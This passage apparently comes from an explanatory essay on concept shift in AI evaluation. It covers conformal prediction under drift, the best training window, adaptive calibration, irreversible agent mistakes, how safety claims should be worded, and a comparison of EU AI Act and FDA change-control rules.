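The paper tests this weighting on electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. With a 90 percent target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2 percent of the true values. Weighting recent examples more heavily raised coverage to 89.0 percent but made the intervals about 7 percent wider. When the prediction model also gave recent data more weight, coverage was 89.3 percent and the intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones. Updating the model therefore worked better than only widening the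 intervals around outdated predictions.

### How much of the past to use

The best amount of past data to train on depends on how fast correct responses change. Suppose a developer fits a model to the latest n labelled examples. Chance variation causes an error of about √(d/n), where d measures how flexible the model is. Outdated examples add to the error. If the distribution moves by at most Δ per example, the oldest of the n examples is out of date by up to nΔ.

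Leaving out constant factors, the total is

√(d/n) + nΔ

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. Setting them equal gives the best window, up to a constant:

1. √(d/n) = nΔ
2. d = n³Δ²
3. n = (d/Δ²)^(1/3), at which each term equals (dΔ)^(1/3)

With d = 1 and a drift of one in a million per example, n is 10,000 and each error is about 1 percent.

| Examples used | Error from chance | Error from drift |
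|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 10% |

Minimising the sum exactly would give a window of about 6,300 examples, but the total error would barely change, from 2.0 to 1.9 percent.

More data of the same age would reduce the error, but waiting for more data would not, since the old examples go out of date in the meantime. Because of the cube root, halving the error requires drift to be eight times slower. A more flexible model also has much larger errors. With d = 1,000, the best window is 100,000 examples and each error is about 10 percent. The formula could apply to a simple correction or a monitor trained on recent labels, but it can't be used to estimate the error of a large language model, for which d would be enormous.

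The guarantee depends on how much correct responses change per labelled example, not per request. Suppose they change by 1 percent a month. If a developer collects 10,000 labels a month, the drift is one in a million per label, as in the table. With only 100 labels a month, the drift is one in 10,000 per label, the best window is about 460 examples, and each error is 4.6 percent. Labelling more often therefore improves the guarantee even if correct responses keep changing at the same monthly rate.

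This theory dates from the 1990s. David Helmbold and Philip Long studied how fast a rule can drift before a learner loses track of it. When some available rule is perfectly accurate at every moment, chance error falls as d/n, which improves the balance. In the case above, it gives a window of 1,000 examples and errors of about 0.1 percent. Peter Bartlett introduced models in which the whole distribution drifts slowly, and Rakesh Barve and Long proved the cube-root bound for them, up to a logarithmic factor.

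These results require the developer to know the speed of change. A later algorithm, published by Alessio Mazzetto and Eli Upfal in 2023, chooses the window from the data. It compares estimates from longer and longer windows and stops when they differ by more than chance would explain. No such method can adapt to a change before the first labels reflecting it arrive.

### Correcting the sets after every answer

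Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the size or speed of the change. Their method needs the correct response to each case before it handles the next. It then updates the miss rate at which it calibrates:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The target miss rate is α, the rate used for case t is αₜ, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct response and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how much αₜ changes after each case. With a 10 percent target and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and makes the next set larger. A success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

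The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping:

1. Adding up T updates shows that αₜ has moved by γ times the difference between the target number of misses, Tα, and the actual number.
2. αₜ can't move far. Below 0, the set contains every possible response, so it cannot miss and αₜ rises again. Above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and αₜ falls.
3. The actual number of misses therefore stays close to the target number.

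In full, if α₁ is the starting value, the average miss rate over T cases differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

Starting at α₁ = 0.1, this is 181/T.

| Cases so far | Largest possible gap from the target | Highest average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.1 points | 28.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 11.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.18 points | 10.2% |

The bound holds even if an adversary chooses every case or the system's own answers change the data. But convergence under performative shift required a limit on how strongly a model affects its data.

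Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices, where the correct value is known after each trading day. Its coverage stayed near 90 percent, with no more variation than chance would produce, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A version without updates fell far below the target.

Most assistants get less feedback than a stock market forecaster. If staff report only some of the company assistant's mistakes, treating every unreported answer as correct would make the sets too small. An adjusted rule could use a random sample of checked answers, but the average would then take longer to settle.

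The guarantee can also hold while the assistant becomes much less useful. After the policy revision, its single answers are right 70 percent of the time. If it can't identify which questions have new answers, it can reach 90 percent coverage by answering two thirds of questions with both "yes" and "no" (2/3 + 1/3 × 70 percent = 90 percent). Staff would get a single answer to only a third of their questions. The company would do better to give the assistant the new policy.

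### A good average can include a disaster

With the settings above, the method can miss 23 times in a row before αₜ drops below 0 and the next set must contain every response. The long-run bound still holds. A step of 0.05 would cut the longest run from this starting point to three misses, but the sets would vary more in size from case to case.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) explains that the step size should be larger when the ideal setting varies more over time. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several methods for handling this choice. A better step size speeds recovery, but none of these methods can undo a mistake.

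If a volatility forecast misses on Monday, a wider interval on Tuesday may balance the error well enough. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a company's accounts, greater caution afterward does not restore them, and a miss rate still counts the deletion the same as giving someone the wrong opening time.

For irreversible mistakes, the relevant figure is the chance that even one occurs during the whole deployment. If each action has an independent chance p of causing one, the chance of at least one in T actions is

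1 − (1 − p)^T

If p is one in 10,000, an agent that takes 10,000 actions has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one such loss. Keeping that chance below 1 percent requires a p of about one in a million. Showing that p is this low, with 95 percent confidence, would take about three million independent trials without a failure. If the correct action then changed, those trials would no longer be reliable evidence about the next action.

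Limiting the damage a mistake can do is usually more practical. A company can keep backups that the agent cannot delete, delay large payments by a day, or require a person's approval. These measures protect against concept shift because they work even when nobody has noticed that the correct action has changed, although approval helps only if the approver knows the current rules.

### What a safety claim should say

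"The assistant is 94 percent accurate" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which answer key was used. For people to be able to check a claim after the correct responses change, it needs to include at least the following information.

| Part of the claim | Example for the company assistant |
|---|---|
| Answer key | The expenses and contract policies in force on 1 October 2026 |
| Inputs | Questions that staff asked in September 2026, half of them about expenses |
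| Result | At most 6 percent of answers wrong, with 95 percent confidence |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or the first change to either policy if that comes sooner |
| Re-test | The finance or legal department relabels a sample of the affected questions, and staff answer them until the assistant passes |

The developer can derive the expiry date from an assumed limit on drift. Suppose the company accepts an error rate of up to 10 percent, and small unannounced changes affect at most 0.5 percent of questions a month. Each affected question adds at most one error, so an error rate of 6 percent would take at least eight months to reach 10 percent. The company should check the assumed limit against its record of past changes and allow for shifts in the mix of questions.

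Announced changes should end the claim for the affected area immediately, and a labelled audit under the new policy can then renew it.

The claim should also specify whether its percentage holds on average over possible calibration sets or, at a stated confidence, for the calibration set in use. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares these two kinds of guarantee. A regulator deciding about one system will usually care more about the second kind.

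Whoever changes the correct answers is usually the first to know that a test is out of date. In the company, this is the finance department, not the developer of the underlying model. A developer with thousands of business customers cannot keep track of all their policies. It can test whether the model applies unfamiliar policies correctly, but each customer has to test the answers under its own policy. Their contract should state who pays for that test and who can switch the system off.

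### Two regulatory schemes

The European Union and the United States both have rules for AI products that change after their first assessment. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications.

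| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider prepares | A plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime (Article 72) | A description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks |
| What requires a new assessment | A "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change to the system that affects its compliance or changes its intended purpose | A significant modification outside the authorised plan |
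| What the provider may change without one | Changes to a system that keeps learning, if the first assessment covered them | Modifications that follow the plan |
| Expiry | Four or five years at most for certificates from outside assessors (Article 44) | No general expiry date for the plan |

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Under its original text, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the US, Congress authorized change control plans by law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

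Both schemes require a new assessment mainly when the product changes, but concept shift can make an unchanged product wrong. For example, in 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. Software that called 135/85 normal was then wrong under the new guideline.

Under the EU's definition, a new medical guideline would not be a substantial modification, because the system itself has not changed. Providers must still monitor performance and evaluate whether their systems continue to comply. This could reveal outdated answers, but only if providers compare the outputs with the new guideline instead of the old one. A monitoring plan should therefore specify the source of the correct answers and how often someone will check it for revisions.

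An FDA plan would suit a foreseeable revision better. A manufacturer could describe in advance how it would update the threshold and which tests the new version must pass, then make the change without a new submission. But the plan only permits the update and does not by itself make the old test result expire when the guideline changes. An unforeseen change in diagnosis might also fall outside the plan.

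The EU scheme is stronger on continuing observation, while the US scheme is stronger on preparing a tested response. A good rule for concept shift would combine these strengths and also be triggered when the correct responses change, even if the product has not.

### Worst-case standards

A regulator could instead require that a system never do certain things, regardless of how often each kind of input occurs. For example, the code around a payment agent could block every payment above £500 that a person has not approved. Engineers might be able to prove that the block works for every possible instruction. Such a proof does not need calibration data, overlap or a fixed mix of inputs, and it covers rare cases that an average would hide.

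The proof still needs a definition of correct behaviour. If the company lowers the limit to £300, the old proof remains valid, but it only proves compliance with the previous limit. Even a rule such as "never pay the same invoice twice" requires a definition of "the same invoice". If a supplier reissues an invoice under a new number, a check based on invoice numbers could pass every test and still allow a second payment.

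Worst-case rules are also easiest to satisfy by doing nothing, since an agent that never pays anyone cannot exceed the limit. The company must therefore separately measure how often the agent completes legitimate payments, and that rate will again depend on the mix of tasks and the current rules.

These standards are most useful when the prohibited outcome is clear, severe and unlikely to become acceptable. For example, a ban on deleting the last backup may stay valid through many changes in office policy. Defining "give good medical advice" for every possible input is much harder, and the definition would need revising whenever the evidence changed.

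Sometimes a system can choose a response that is acceptable whichever plausible answer is correct. If the courier company may soon ban power banks from its planes, its assistant can direct customers to the current rules instead of answering yes or no. This is less convenient, and an assistant that did it for every question would be no more useful than a search page. For the few questions whose answers are likely to change and where mistakes have serious consequences, it may be the best response until new labels arrive.
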